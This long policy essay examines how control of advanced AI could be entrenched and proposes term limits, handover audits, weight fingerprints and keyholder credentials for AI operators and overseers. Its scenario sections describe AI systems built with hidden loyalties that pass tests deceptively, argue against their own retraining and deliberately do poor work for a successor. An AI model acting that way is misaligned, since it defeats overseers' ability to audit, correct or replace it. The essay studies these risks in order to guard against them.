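A holder who no longer needed anyone inside a company or country might still face rivals outside it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligence (AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field) to overpower everyone else. On this view, even a small lead in automated AI research would keep growing until the leader had weapons and defences good enough to disarm opponents easily and could stop their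 AI programmes by threat or force.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a simple calculation to show how a small lead can grow even if the leader has no special advantage. Suppose every economy follows the same path, so that its size at time *t* is exp(*t*²), where exp(*z*) means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*. One economy is a single period ahead of another. The ratio of their sizes is

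exp((*t* + 1)²) / exp(*t*²) = exp(2*t* + 1).

The leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth the ratio would stay the same, but here it rises because growth itself speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause this acceleration by automating research and then industry. They add that a leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals and good sites for power stations, or to influence regulation, before others saw how much these would matter.

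### Power as an asset

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, offers a more general model, which is not about AI. Power in the model is something people can build up, such as money for lobbying, political connections or weapons. It wears away without upkeep, and it raises the chance of winning conflicts over resources. If three players have power *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the first player's chance of winning is

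exp(λ*x*₁) / [exp(λ*x*₁) + exp(λ*x*₂) + exp(λ*x*₃)],

where λ measures how strongly power affects the result. If λ is zero, the conflict is a lottery. If λ is very large, the strongest player almost always wins.

The table shows results for λ = 4. The last two columns give the increase, in percentage points, in a player's chance of winning from adding 0.01 to that player's power.

| Power of the three players | Leader's chance | Each rival's chance | Leader's gain from more power | Each rival's gain from more power |
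|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 79% | 11% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 96% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Evenly matched players gain a lot from a little more power, so they all keep investing and none pulls ahead. Once a gap opens, extra power is worth less to everyone, especially those behind. The leader therefore invests more than the others, and the gap widens until they give up and let their power decline. A large early lead ends in what Papazyan calls dictatorship. If two players start close together and well ahead of a third, those two end up sharing power.

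In Papazyan's model, three equal players can stay equal, but a large group cannot, because nobody gains enough by investing against so many equals. With the costs used in one simulation, his condition for lasting equality holds for up to twelve players and fails for thirteen. Only a few companies lead in AI, so the model allows for a lasting balance between them, provided they stay close.

In the model, dictatorship can last indefinitely even with rotation. Each player serves for only one period but inherits the power of the player before. Venice's Council of Ten similarly grew stronger while its members changed every year.

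Short terms might even make the imbalance worse. Papazyan finds that if players cared enough about the distant future, equality would become the only stable outcome, because catching up would be worth the effort. A company leader with two years left has less reason to start a ten-year project to catch a rival. This is an inference from Papazyan's model, which does not include companies or term limits.

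Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for AI. The first is that gaining power quickly takes disproportionately more effort than gaining it slowly, which stops anyone from pulling far ahead of a close rival. AI that improved itself might weaken this limit. The second is that players cannot join forces, whereas in practice several weaker companies or countries might combine against a leader. Papazyan plans to study coalitions in later work and says his results describe competition without outside intervention.

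### Leaving office and keeping control

The most direct way to keep control after leaving would be through secretly loyal AI systems. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive whose engineers are obedient AI systems orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation builds that loyalty into the next, until a later model runs military equipment or government offices. The army might test that model thoroughly, but the loyalty would have originated years earlier inside the company, and the models could try hard to pass the tests.

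After the chief executive leaves on time, a successor might ask the company's AI whether to retrain it from scratch. The AI could give plausible reasons not to, such as cost or the risk of falling behind. It could also deliberately do bad work for the successor while doing excellent work for its former boss.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. The work required many technical people, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. Experiments in October and November 2026 found that harmful training data can pass screening and still change how a model behaves. This falls short of a loyalty that survives several generations of models, but it makes screening a weaker defence. Auditors would also struggle if their AI tools were less capable than the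 company's, or if the company did not let them examine the model's internals.

A holder could also keep control through training choices that everyone can see. For example, a founder could train a company's models to treat the founder's published writings as the final authority on what the company's mission means. A successor could see this rule and want to change it, but hospitals, banks and the army might already depend on the models' behaviour, and changing it might mean retraining and retesting everything at once. If AI systems did the retraining, the successor would need the cooperation of the same models they wanted to change.

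Such choices can be benign. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties, which also restricts later holders. Unlike the founder's rule, which takes decisions away from successors, a refusal to help with coups protects their chance to have a turn. Many rules would be harder to judge. A rule that the models must protect the company's independence could stop a foreign spy, but it could also obstruct a regulator.

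### Systems that go on enforcing a ruler's aims

A system with a hidden loyalty to a person loses its source of orders when that person dies, but a system that pursues the person's aims can continue without further orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Each copy would start with the same loyalty as the first, whereas human officials change their minds, retire and raise children who disagree with them.

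They compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the words exactly. Later readers still interpret the words in their own way, but a stored model could preserve much of the founder's interpretation too, because officials could ask it what the founder would have wanted in a situation the founder never foresaw.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the longest version of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Digital data can survive for as long as someone keeps several copies and repairs any that become damaged. An institution run by AI could check its current systems against a stored original and reset any that had drifted from their purpose. The three conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided it was strong enough to defeat any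 outside challenge, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up.

Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could program their automated armies to enforce a treaty, which might then continue even if both governments came to regret it. Later officials would have no say over the treaty, however regularly they rotated.

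### Ten holders or one?

Rotation can raise the risk of lock-in because it gives more people the opportunity to cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of wanting to entrench themselves permanently, and that doing so takes three years in office.

If terms last two years and someone always enforces the limit, no holder has enough time to entrench themselves, so the risk is zero. If terms last four years, every holder has enough time. With a 5% chance that each holder wants to entrench, the chance that at least one of ten successive holders tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single lifelong holder.

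The advantage of short terms depends heavily on enforcement. Modern presidents who tried to get past a term limit succeeded about two-thirds of the time. If AI holders with two-year terms succeeded as often, each would have a 3.3% chance of both wanting to stay and succeeding. The chance that at least one of ten holders would do so is 29%, still far higher than the risk from one lifelong holder.

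But a lifelong holder may change. Someone who takes control at forty with modest aims could come to fear enemies or believe that nobody else can do the job. Suppose the holder starts with the same 5% chance of wanting to entrench themselves, and each later four-year period brings a further chance that they will start to want this.

| New chance in each later period | Lifelong holder, over forty years | Ten holders with four-year terms |
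|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 13% | 40% |
| 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% |

The case for terms longer than the entrenchment time therefore depends on whether the controller's aims would shift more if one person stayed in power or if someone new took over. Choosing one person carefully is safer if people's aims are mostly fixed. If power tends to corrupt, frequent replacement is safer, even though it gives more people a turn in control. Nobody has good data on how much power changes people's aims for anything like advanced AI.

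The 5% figure is also a guess. With ten holders, the total risk would be about 10% if the figure were 1%, and 94% if it were 25%. About a quarter of the presidents in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues tried to stay past their limit, although most of them wanted another term or two rather than permanent control. A post that offered a chance of permanent control might also attract people who wanted it.

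Short terms give little protection when the departing holder chooses the next one. Suppose entrenchment takes six years and terms last four, so one holder can't finish it alone. If the holders' aims are independent, the chance that two in a row want to entrench at some point in ten terms is only about 2%. If every holder can choose a like-minded successor, any of the first nine can start entrenchment and pick someone to finish it, which raises the risk to 37%.

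### Is the time needed shrinking?

A term length that is safe today could be too long in a few years if AI progress speeds up. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

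METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it was a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

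The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted material that might help other developers speed up.

Suppose entrenchment required as much technical progress as Anthropic would have made in six years at its old pace.

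| Pace of progress compared with before | Time needed | Would a four-year term be short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.5 years | Yes |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 years | Yes, barely |
| 2 times | 3 years | No |
| 2.9 times | 2.1 years | No |

This treats entrenchment as a purely technical job. A holder would also have to win contracts with the army, gain officials' trust and get the systems into use, and those steps may not speed up as much. If they took half of the six years and only the technical half ran twice as fast, the total would be four and a half years, so a four-year term would still be short enough. Even if the technical work were instant, the other steps would still take three years. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, so its results are weak evidence of how quickly a holder could win over generals and officials.

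The people who have to enforce the limit would not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. At that rate, a four-year term would contain as much technical change as forty ordinary years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 running ten times faster, which would have left the two sides 31 hours to settle it. If a court took two years to rule on a holder who refused to leave, the situation would have changed greatly by the time it ruled.

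Very short terms would not solve this, because more power would pass to the permanent staff. A staff member might then have ten years to entrench themselves, even if every official holder left on time.

### The 2017 dispute over initial control

OpenAI's founders argued about whether an early holder would step down. In 2017 emails, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman explained why they doubted Elon Musk's promise that his initial control would soon shrink. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI and that he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on being chief executive of the new company so that everyone would know who was in charge. They thought his behaviour in the negotiation predicted his later conduct better than his stated intentions did.

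They also reminded him that they had created OpenAI because they feared that Demis Hassabis, who led the rival company DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it was a bad idea to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when other designs would rule that out. This argument would apply even if he was sincere, because he could later change his mind and the structure would let him act on it.

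Musk's proposal had some merit, since a new company that needs a great deal of money may also need someone who can make decisions quickly. But he did not answer the objection. He replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left its board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, which he later sued, when the founders discussed succession he had also talked about his children controlling AGI. If that is accurate, control might have passed from him to them.

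Sutskever and Brockman expected the temptation to grow as the company got closer to AGI. In the worked example, this would make a holder more likely over time to want to entrench themselves, which favours rotation over a lifelong holder. Both men had doubts about Sam Altman as well, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while none of them knows who will end up ahead. OpenAI's founders were close to that position in 2017, when the organization was small and nobody had built anything like AGI, but they still could not agree on who should give up control or when.

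### The sceptics' case

Many people doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead for lock-in to be possible. Some of them hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much human work and may concentrate wealth, but will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

Competition between companies supports the sceptics so far. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, at some point. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. At the end of 2026, the three companies were still competing closely. The prediction could still come true for the three as a group, which would resemble the shared dominance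 in Papazyan's model.

However, several strong companies would not protect a country from its own government, because a president could order loyal systems from all of them. Forethought therefore thinks the risk remains serious with several projects, though it is much higher with only one.

A private holder also depends on other companies' factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Data centres need huge amounts of electricity and stand in places that governments can reach. The American export controls on Anthropic's models showed that a state can already interrupt a leading company's business. An executive who tried to take over a country would have to keep getting chips and power until AI could build replacements for both supplies.

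This dependence restrains heads of state much less, at least in the United States or China, because they already control the police, the army and the power supply. They would still need chips from abroad, but a large existing stock would probably be enough to run a loyal workforce for years, even if it was too small to keep up with foreign rivals.

Sceptics can also point to past rulers whose plans for lasting control failed. China's First Emperor planned for his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it collapsed about fifteen years after he united the country. Nazi leaders promised a thousand-year Reich but ruled for only twelve years. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and said he had left everything securely tied up. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy, and Spain had a new constitution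 within about three years.

Franco's plan failed because it relied on people who could change their minds. A loyal AI system might not change its mind, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think past failures are a poor guide. Their argument applies best to regimes that fell from within. Nazi Germany lost a war, and stored copies of a loyal model would not have changed the size of the armies against it. Some regimes have also lasted a long time without AI, such as that of the Kim family, which has ruled North Korea since 1948 and passed on power twice.

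A regime that kept restoring the same model would also fall behind any rivals that kept improving theirs. To keep up, it would have to update its own systems, and each update could change or erase the founder's aims. It could avoid this risk only if it had no serious rivals or could reliably transfer the same aims from one model to the next.

Nobody yet knows how to make that transfer reliable. Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of the dominance doctrine assume the operators of superintelligence will be able to control it, while others expect humanity to lose control of such systems. Forethought thinks a coup could happen whether or not people can control them. If the systems only appeared loyal, a leader might take power with their help and then lose it to them, leaving no person with control of AI to pass on.

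## What would a workable rotation rule for AI control contain?

A workable rule would give short terms to the people who operate advanced AI and long terms to the people who supervise them, and it would automatically cut off access for anyone who leaves either role. No published proposal combines these parts, so the "model rule" set out here is new, and nobody has tested its numbers or procedures. It borrows from existing offices and from Forethought's advice on preventing coups, and each borrowed part is cited.

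### Long terms and yearly turns in practice

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, and one term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. The Federal Reserve says these long, overlapping terms insulate them from day-to-day political pressure. Most governors leave much earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) puts average service since 1936 at 6.8 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center explains that most governors are finishing someone else's term, and that many are academics who would lose tenure if they left their universities for more than two or three years.

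Dismissal has not been the reason. When Donald Trump tried to fire the governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies, no president had removed a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913, according to Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

FBI directors have been less secure in office. Congress limited them to a single ten-year term in 1976, after J. Edgar Hoover had run the bureau for nearly 48 years and an acting director had briefed Richard Nixon's White House daily on the Watergate investigation. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) explains that Congress wanted to keep directors from becoming too powerful to control and presidents from using the bureau for politics. The law did little to restrain presidents, because it set no conditions on removing a director.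 The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* records two dismissals, of William Sessions in 1993 and James Comey in 2017. Of the seven directors who have left since 1976, only Robert Mueller served at least ten years.

Each year, Switzerland's parliament elects one of the seven members of the government, the Federal Council, as president. In the nineteenth century, a few influential councillors won repeatedly, and the Federal Council lists two men who each held the presidency six times. Since the 1890s, parliament has chosen presidents by seniority, a custom Swissinfo credits with ending campaigns and attempts to cling to office.

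Swiss presidents also give up very little when their term as president ends. They chair meetings and represent the country, but all seven councillors govern together, and the former president remains one of them. The Swiss Federal Council's *The seven members of the Federal Council* shows that Guy Parmelin, president for 2026, has sat on the council since 2016. Councillors have no term limit, and parliament has voted out only four of them since 1848. The Swiss example therefore supports rotating the chair yearly among equals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a powerful chief executive would leave on time.

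### Which posts should rotate?

The model rule covers every post that lets its holder, alone or with a few others, decide how a developer trains, uses or shares an advanced system. At a company, this includes the chief executive, the head of security and anyone who can approve a training run alone. It also includes founders with a veto or extra votes, whom Huawei left out of its rotation. Votes that come with shares can't rotate on a schedule, so they need a sunset clause.

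A rule this broad could remove hundreds of skilled engineers. For most of them, it is better to limit their power than their time in the job. Forethought recommends dividing development between teams, requiring several people to approve sensitive access, and designing security to withstand even the most senior executives. An engineer who needs the agreement of two people on other teams to alter a model does not control it, so they can stay for thirty years. These measures slow work, and Forethought warns that companies under pressure may drop security measures that reduce productivity too much.

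### How long should a term be?

Suppose a nine-person board supervises an AI developer, and one appointer, such as a president, fills every vacancy. If members serve for six years and three seats come up every two years, an appointer in power for four years normally fills six seats, a majority. If members serve for nine years and one seat comes up every year, the same appointer normally fills four.

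| Terms on a nine-seat board | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, three seats every two years | 6 | 9 |
| Nine years, one seat every year | 4 | 8 |
| Eighteen years, one seat every two years | 2 | 4 |

The last row is a proposal for the US Supreme Court. In *Term Limits & Democratic Renewal*, the law professor Kermit Roosevelt (2026) defends eighteen-year terms because they would give every president two appointments in four years. Today justices can time their retirements so that a president they like picks their replacement. Roosevelt imagines a party that wins the presidency only once every twelve or sixteen years and still keeps a 6–3 majority forever.

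The size of the board hardly matters. If a board has *n* seats, members serve for *t* years and the appointer is in power for *y* years, the appointer fills about

*n* × *y* / *t*

seats. This is more than half of *n* whenever *t* is less than 2*y*. To keep a four-year appointer from choosing a majority, members must serve for more than eight years. An eight-year appointer requires terms of more than sixteen. The Federal Reserve's 14-year terms fall short of that, and a president who serves for eight years can expect to fill four of its seven seats.

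In this formula *t* is the time members actually serve, which may be much shorter than the statutory term. Jimmy Carter appointed six Fed governors in four years, although the schedule would have given him two. If members with nine-year terms left after 6.8 years on average, as Fed governors have, an appointer in office for four years would fill about five of the nine seats and have a majority after all. An appointer also gains from making members' lives unpleasant enough that they resign.

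Conversable Economist's *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014) gives another reason for staggering the Fed's terms, which is that it keeps experienced members on the board while occasionally adding a new voice. But this assumes that empty seats are filled. The dates in the Congressional Research Service's report imply that the board was full for only about two-fifths of the time between August 1979 and May 2026, and four of its seven seats were empty at one point in 2018.

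Long terms make capture harder but also give each member more time to entrench themselves. A nine-year term, which is longer than Anthropic has existed, would be more than enough if a member with access to the systems could do so in three or four years.

### Short terms for operators, long terms for overseers

The model rule deals with this by dividing authority between operators and overseers. Operators run the developer, decide what to train and release, and have access to the systems. They serve for two years, with at most one renewal. Nine overseers serve for nine years each, and one leaves every year. They appoint and dismiss the operators, approve the riskiest training runs and releases, and read the reports of outside examiners, but they cannot log in to the systems, change a model or give it instructions.

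Overseers have plenty of time to seize control but, like the Venetian doge, few means of doing so, while operators have the means but much less time. The overseers take one-year turns as chair, as Swiss councillors do, so that nobody becomes their permanent leader.

This division has drawbacks. Operators have to leave about when they know the work well. Important decisions take longer because two groups must agree, and after an accident each can blame the other. The overseers also depend on the operators for information, so they need their own technical staff and the right to question engineers without an executive present.

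A like-minded majority of overseers could also choose a series of like-minded operators, who might together entrench their control over successive terms. The model rule therefore has someone other than the overseers choose the examiners who inspect the systems at each change of operator.

### One term or two?

A workable rule would limit overseers to a single term, because an overseer who hoped for a second would have a reason to please whoever granted it. Kermit Roosevelt similarly argues that a long, nonrenewable term protects judges' independence just as well as life tenure does. He notes that no other modern democracy appoints its highest judges for life.

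The choice is closer for operators. A possible second term gives them a reason to perform well, provided the overseers are willing to refuse it. But in Gieczewski's model of elections, limits of two or more terms can lead voters to prefer an incumbent near the limit to an equally able challenger, because the incumbent will have to leave sooner and open the contest to new candidates. Overseers might renew a mediocre operator for the same reason. The model rule still allows one renewal, but only after an outside examination as thorough as the one at a handover. If an operator took three years to become entrenched, examiners would have a chance to notice after two.

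A rotation rule has to count partial terms. A Fed governor can serve only one full term, but someone who first completes a predecessor's term can then receive a full one, and so could serve almost 28 years. Under the model rule, any service of more than a year counts as a term.

### How long should people stay away?

The model rule permanently bars operators from returning to a controlling post at the same developer, because a cooling-off period alone would let two allies alternate in the post indefinitely. It also makes them wait four years before taking a controlling post at another developer, since executives could otherwise swap companies.

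A workable rule would bar former overseers from working for the developer, its large investors or its suppliers for two years, because the hope of a job can sway even an honest overseer, as it could one of Anthropic's trustees. Kermit Roosevelt thinks similar worries about term-limited judges are fanciful, since a corrupt judge with life tenure could also do a company favours, resign and collect the reward. That is true of outright bribery, but his argument doesn't cover people who are swayed without making a corrupt deal.

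Every such restriction makes the post less attractive. Many people who understand these systems work in the industry or expect to, and some would refuse nine years as an overseer followed by two years of exclusion. Paying former overseers a salary during those two years would help.

### Who chooses, and should they use a lottery?

If one person appoints every member, the public knows whom to blame for a bad choice, but that person can pack the board. Letting sitting members choose newcomers, as Anthropic's trustees do, keeps outsiders from packing it but can produce a closed group. The seats could also be divided, so that three institutions each fill three of the nine and none can appoint a majority, however long the terms are. This fails if one leader gains control of two of the institutions, and members may come to see themselves as delegates of whoever chose them.

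The model rule selects overseers by lottery from qualified candidates. Several institutions, such as courts, universities and professional bodies, each name one member of a selection panel. The panel publishes a list of sixty people with enough technical or public experience. Anyone may object to a name, as Athenians could, and a public draw then fills one seat a year.

Suppose a president has managed to get twenty allies onto the list of sixty. Over four years of drawing one name a year, the chance that all four would be allies is

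(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57),

or about 1%. A president who appointed members directly would get four out of four. The lottery also removes the reward for driving members out, because another draw fills the empty seat.

The lottery's weak point is the panel, because anyone who controlled it could fill the list with allies, and the draw would then make the result look fair. Long, staggered terms still help protect against this, since the allies would need about five years to become a majority of the board. If the list were not rigged, shorter terms would work almost as well.

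Overseers would choose operators on merit, and the departing operator would have no say. A lottery would be a poor way to choose them. Sixty people might all be good enough to sit on a board of nine, but one might be far better than the rest at running a laboratory, and a single bad draw would put the wrong person in charge.

### A handover, step by step

The timetable below combines Forethought's recommendations for preventing hidden loyalties with new steps for a change of operator.

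| Time | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before | Outside examiners start looking for hidden loyalties | Audit from Forethought, timing new |
| Three months before | The successor starts, and both people must approve any change to a model | New |
| One month before | The departing operator hands over a full list of standing instructions | New |
| Last day | The old access expires and the successor receives new credentials | New |
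| Following six months | The former operator answers questions but has no access | New |
| One year after | Examiners inspect the systems again | New |

The examiners would need much more than permission to chat with the model. Forethought recommends access to its internal workings, its training data, the code that trained it, the code that generated the data and the detailed history of changes to that code. If a company refuses, Forethought's second choice is to give an internal team full access and outsiders less. This would be a serious weakness at a handover, because the internal team has been working for the person who is leaving.

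Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing it in several places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing any weight would almost certainly change it. Comparing the stored code with a new one on the last day would therefore show whether anyone had altered the model since training. This check would miss a loyalty built in during training, so it cannot replace the examination.

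Standing instructions are orders that a system follows until somebody cancels them. They include its written rules of behaviour, hidden prompts, scheduled tasks and any ranking of whose orders come first. For example, a standing instruction might require a company's AI agents to inform the chief executive before answering a regulator. A successor who didn't know about this instruction would leave it in force. Under the model rule, instructions that favour a particular person end automatically on the outgoing controller's last day, and the successor must confirm the others, except for safety instructions. Those continue until the successor and the overseers agree to change them, because letting them lapse could leave the system without protection during the busiest week of the handover.

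If the examiners find a hidden loyalty, the developer goes back to the last model that predates it and retrains from there. This could set the company back by months, which gives everyone there a reason to hope that the examiners find nothing. Examiners should therefore report to the company, the overseers and the public authorities at the same time.

While two people serve together, joint approval lets either block the other, and they may quarrel, as some of the West German Greens did with their successors. Three months together is a compromise, long enough for the newcomer to learn who does what and short enough for the two to tolerate each other. In an emergency, either can pause a system alone. The Swiss president has a similar power to order urgent precautionary measures, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council*. Neither operator can use an emergency to extend a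 term.

### Keeping incumbents from changing the rule

The people subject to the limit must not be able to amend it, because a founder or president with that power would probably find a good reason to use it. The model rule requires both the overseers and an outside body, such as a court or legislature, to consent to any amendment. No amendment applies to anyone already in office.

The second requirement matters even when an outside body decides. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director*, Congress passed a law in 2011 that allowed Mueller two more years as FBI director as his ten-year term was ending. A U.S. Senate report praised his work in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The extension was short, and Mueller left in September 2013. But supporters of any capable office-holder in a dangerous period could make the same case for an extension, and advanced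 AI may produce many dangerous periods.

Refusing every extension will sometimes remove the best person available. Gieczewski considers term limits that voters can extend as they go. In his model, voters remove bad incumbents and keep good ones, but where strong incumbents scare off challengers, voters also remove the very best because they fear tyranny. These voters are free to refuse an extension, but overseers who depend on the operator for information and computing power might not be.

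### Enforcement from outside

Courts can enforce a term, but slowly. Cook sued three days after Trump's letter dismissing her, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 29 June 2026 that she could stay while her case continued. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the vote was 5–4 and that the court left Trump free to try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that by November a White House committee was considering whether there was cause to fire her, and that she had refused to appear before it.

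Cook kept working for those ten months because the court left her in place. A holder of AI who refused to leave could use the same amount of time to train new systems or move copies of old ones. Under the model rule, an operator's credentials therefore expire on the last day of the term, and issuing new ones requires approval from three of five keyholders, who work for separate organisations outside the developer. Nobody has to prove in court that the holder should go, although the holder can still sue.

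Keyholders would become powerful. Three of them acting together could lock out a legitimate operator or demand favours for letting one in, so they too need fixed terms and a court that can overrule them. The lock works only on machines that enforce it, so an operator who had secretly copied the weights to other computers could keep running the AI there. Stopping that would take police, soldiers or the electricity supplier.

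### A safe way to leave

Someone who expects to be ruined after leaving office has a strong reason to stay, as Caesar may have had. The model rule gives a departing operator a pension, covers legal costs for disputes over ordinary decisions made in office, and promises that only an independent prosecutor can bring charges over those decisions. A successor should not be able to use the company's lawyers or the state's police to retaliate against a predecessor.

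The protection depends on an honest handover. An operator keeps it after reporting an improper instruction during the last month, but loses it by concealing a hidden loyalty. It also covers operators who admit to having given themselves secret privileges. Some people will find this unjust, but without protection nobody would admit it, and examiners may not be good enough to find what the operator hid.

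### A company's oversight trust

Under the model rule, Anthropic's trustees, who can now renew their one-year terms without limit, would serve only once. Because there would be five seats instead of nine, keeping the same pattern would mean ten-year terms, with one seat opening every two years. An outside panel would draw up the list for the lottery. The trustees would choose the directors who appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive would serve for at most four years. The founders' special voting share would need an end date.

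The most likely failure is that the trustees never use their power. They work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. They also know that staff might follow a popular founder to a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Executives would find it harder to withhold information from a trust that had its own engineers and received reports directly from examiners. The company would have to pay for these in advance, through an endowment it could not take back, because executives could use a yearly budget to punish a trust that opposed them. Even then, five well-informed trustees might reasonably decide that losing most of the staff was worse than keeping a chief executive too long.

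### A government office that supervises AI

A national AI office could have nine commissioners who serve nine-year terms, license large training runs and order unsafe systems offline. In the United States, however, a president could now probably fire all nine on the first day in office.

On the same day as Cook's case, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling likely covers other commissions that issue binding regulations, decide cases or sue companies. An AI office would do all three. The court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new office would lack. The Constitution also lets the president nominate the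 most senior officials, so a lottery could probably only suggest names.

A purge by the president is therefore the most likely failure. Like the FBI director's ten-year term, nine-year terms would limit how long commissioners could serve but would not guarantee that any of them served that long. Having nine seats offers no protection once the person who fills them can also remove commissioners at will.

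According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may still be able to require a quorum, so that the commission cannot act with too few members, and more than a simple majority for decisions. If members were purged and the Senate refused to confirm replacements, the commission could not act. That would stop developers who need a licence before a large training run, so they would press the president and Senate to fill the seats. But if developers may go ahead unless the commission objects, a commission that cannot act cannot stop them. A country that cannot protect its commissioners from removal should therefore prefer licences.

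Congress could also put the examiners in its own branch, under an official like the comptroller general, who heads its audit office and serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so these examiners could inspect and report but not shut anything down. Countries whose constitutions allow independent regulators have more freedom and could protect examiners from early removal during a nine-year term.

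### An international AI project

If several countries built the most advanced systems together, the model rule would require the operator to come from a different country each time. The overseers' lottery would draw from regional lists so that no region held more than three of the nine seats, and the chair could pass between countries every year. The UN Security Council changes its president every month, but its five permanent members keep their vetoes, so the treaty would also have to forbid permanent vetoes.

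The most likely failure is that the host country keeps control of the project. Its police guard the buildings and its power stations run the machines, so a foreign operator with valid credentials can do little if soldiers block the entrance. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain shared authority over the atomic bomb, as a model for dividing decisions between countries. But the work took place mainly in the United States, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most of the results.

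Putting data centres in three countries would prevent any one host from stopping the project. But each site able to run the model needs a complete copy of the weights, so three governments, rather than one, could steal the model. Members could make theft less useful by spreading the computing power so evenly that no host could train a successor model alone.

Hidden loyalties would also be hardest to find here. Forethought argues that a single leading project would know far more than any outsider about how to create and detect them, and that its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing the checking might be disloyal. Several projects with similar abilities can check each other's systems. An international project that absorbed all its rivals would lose those independent checks, and its rotating operators would have to trust an audit that no outsider could repeat.
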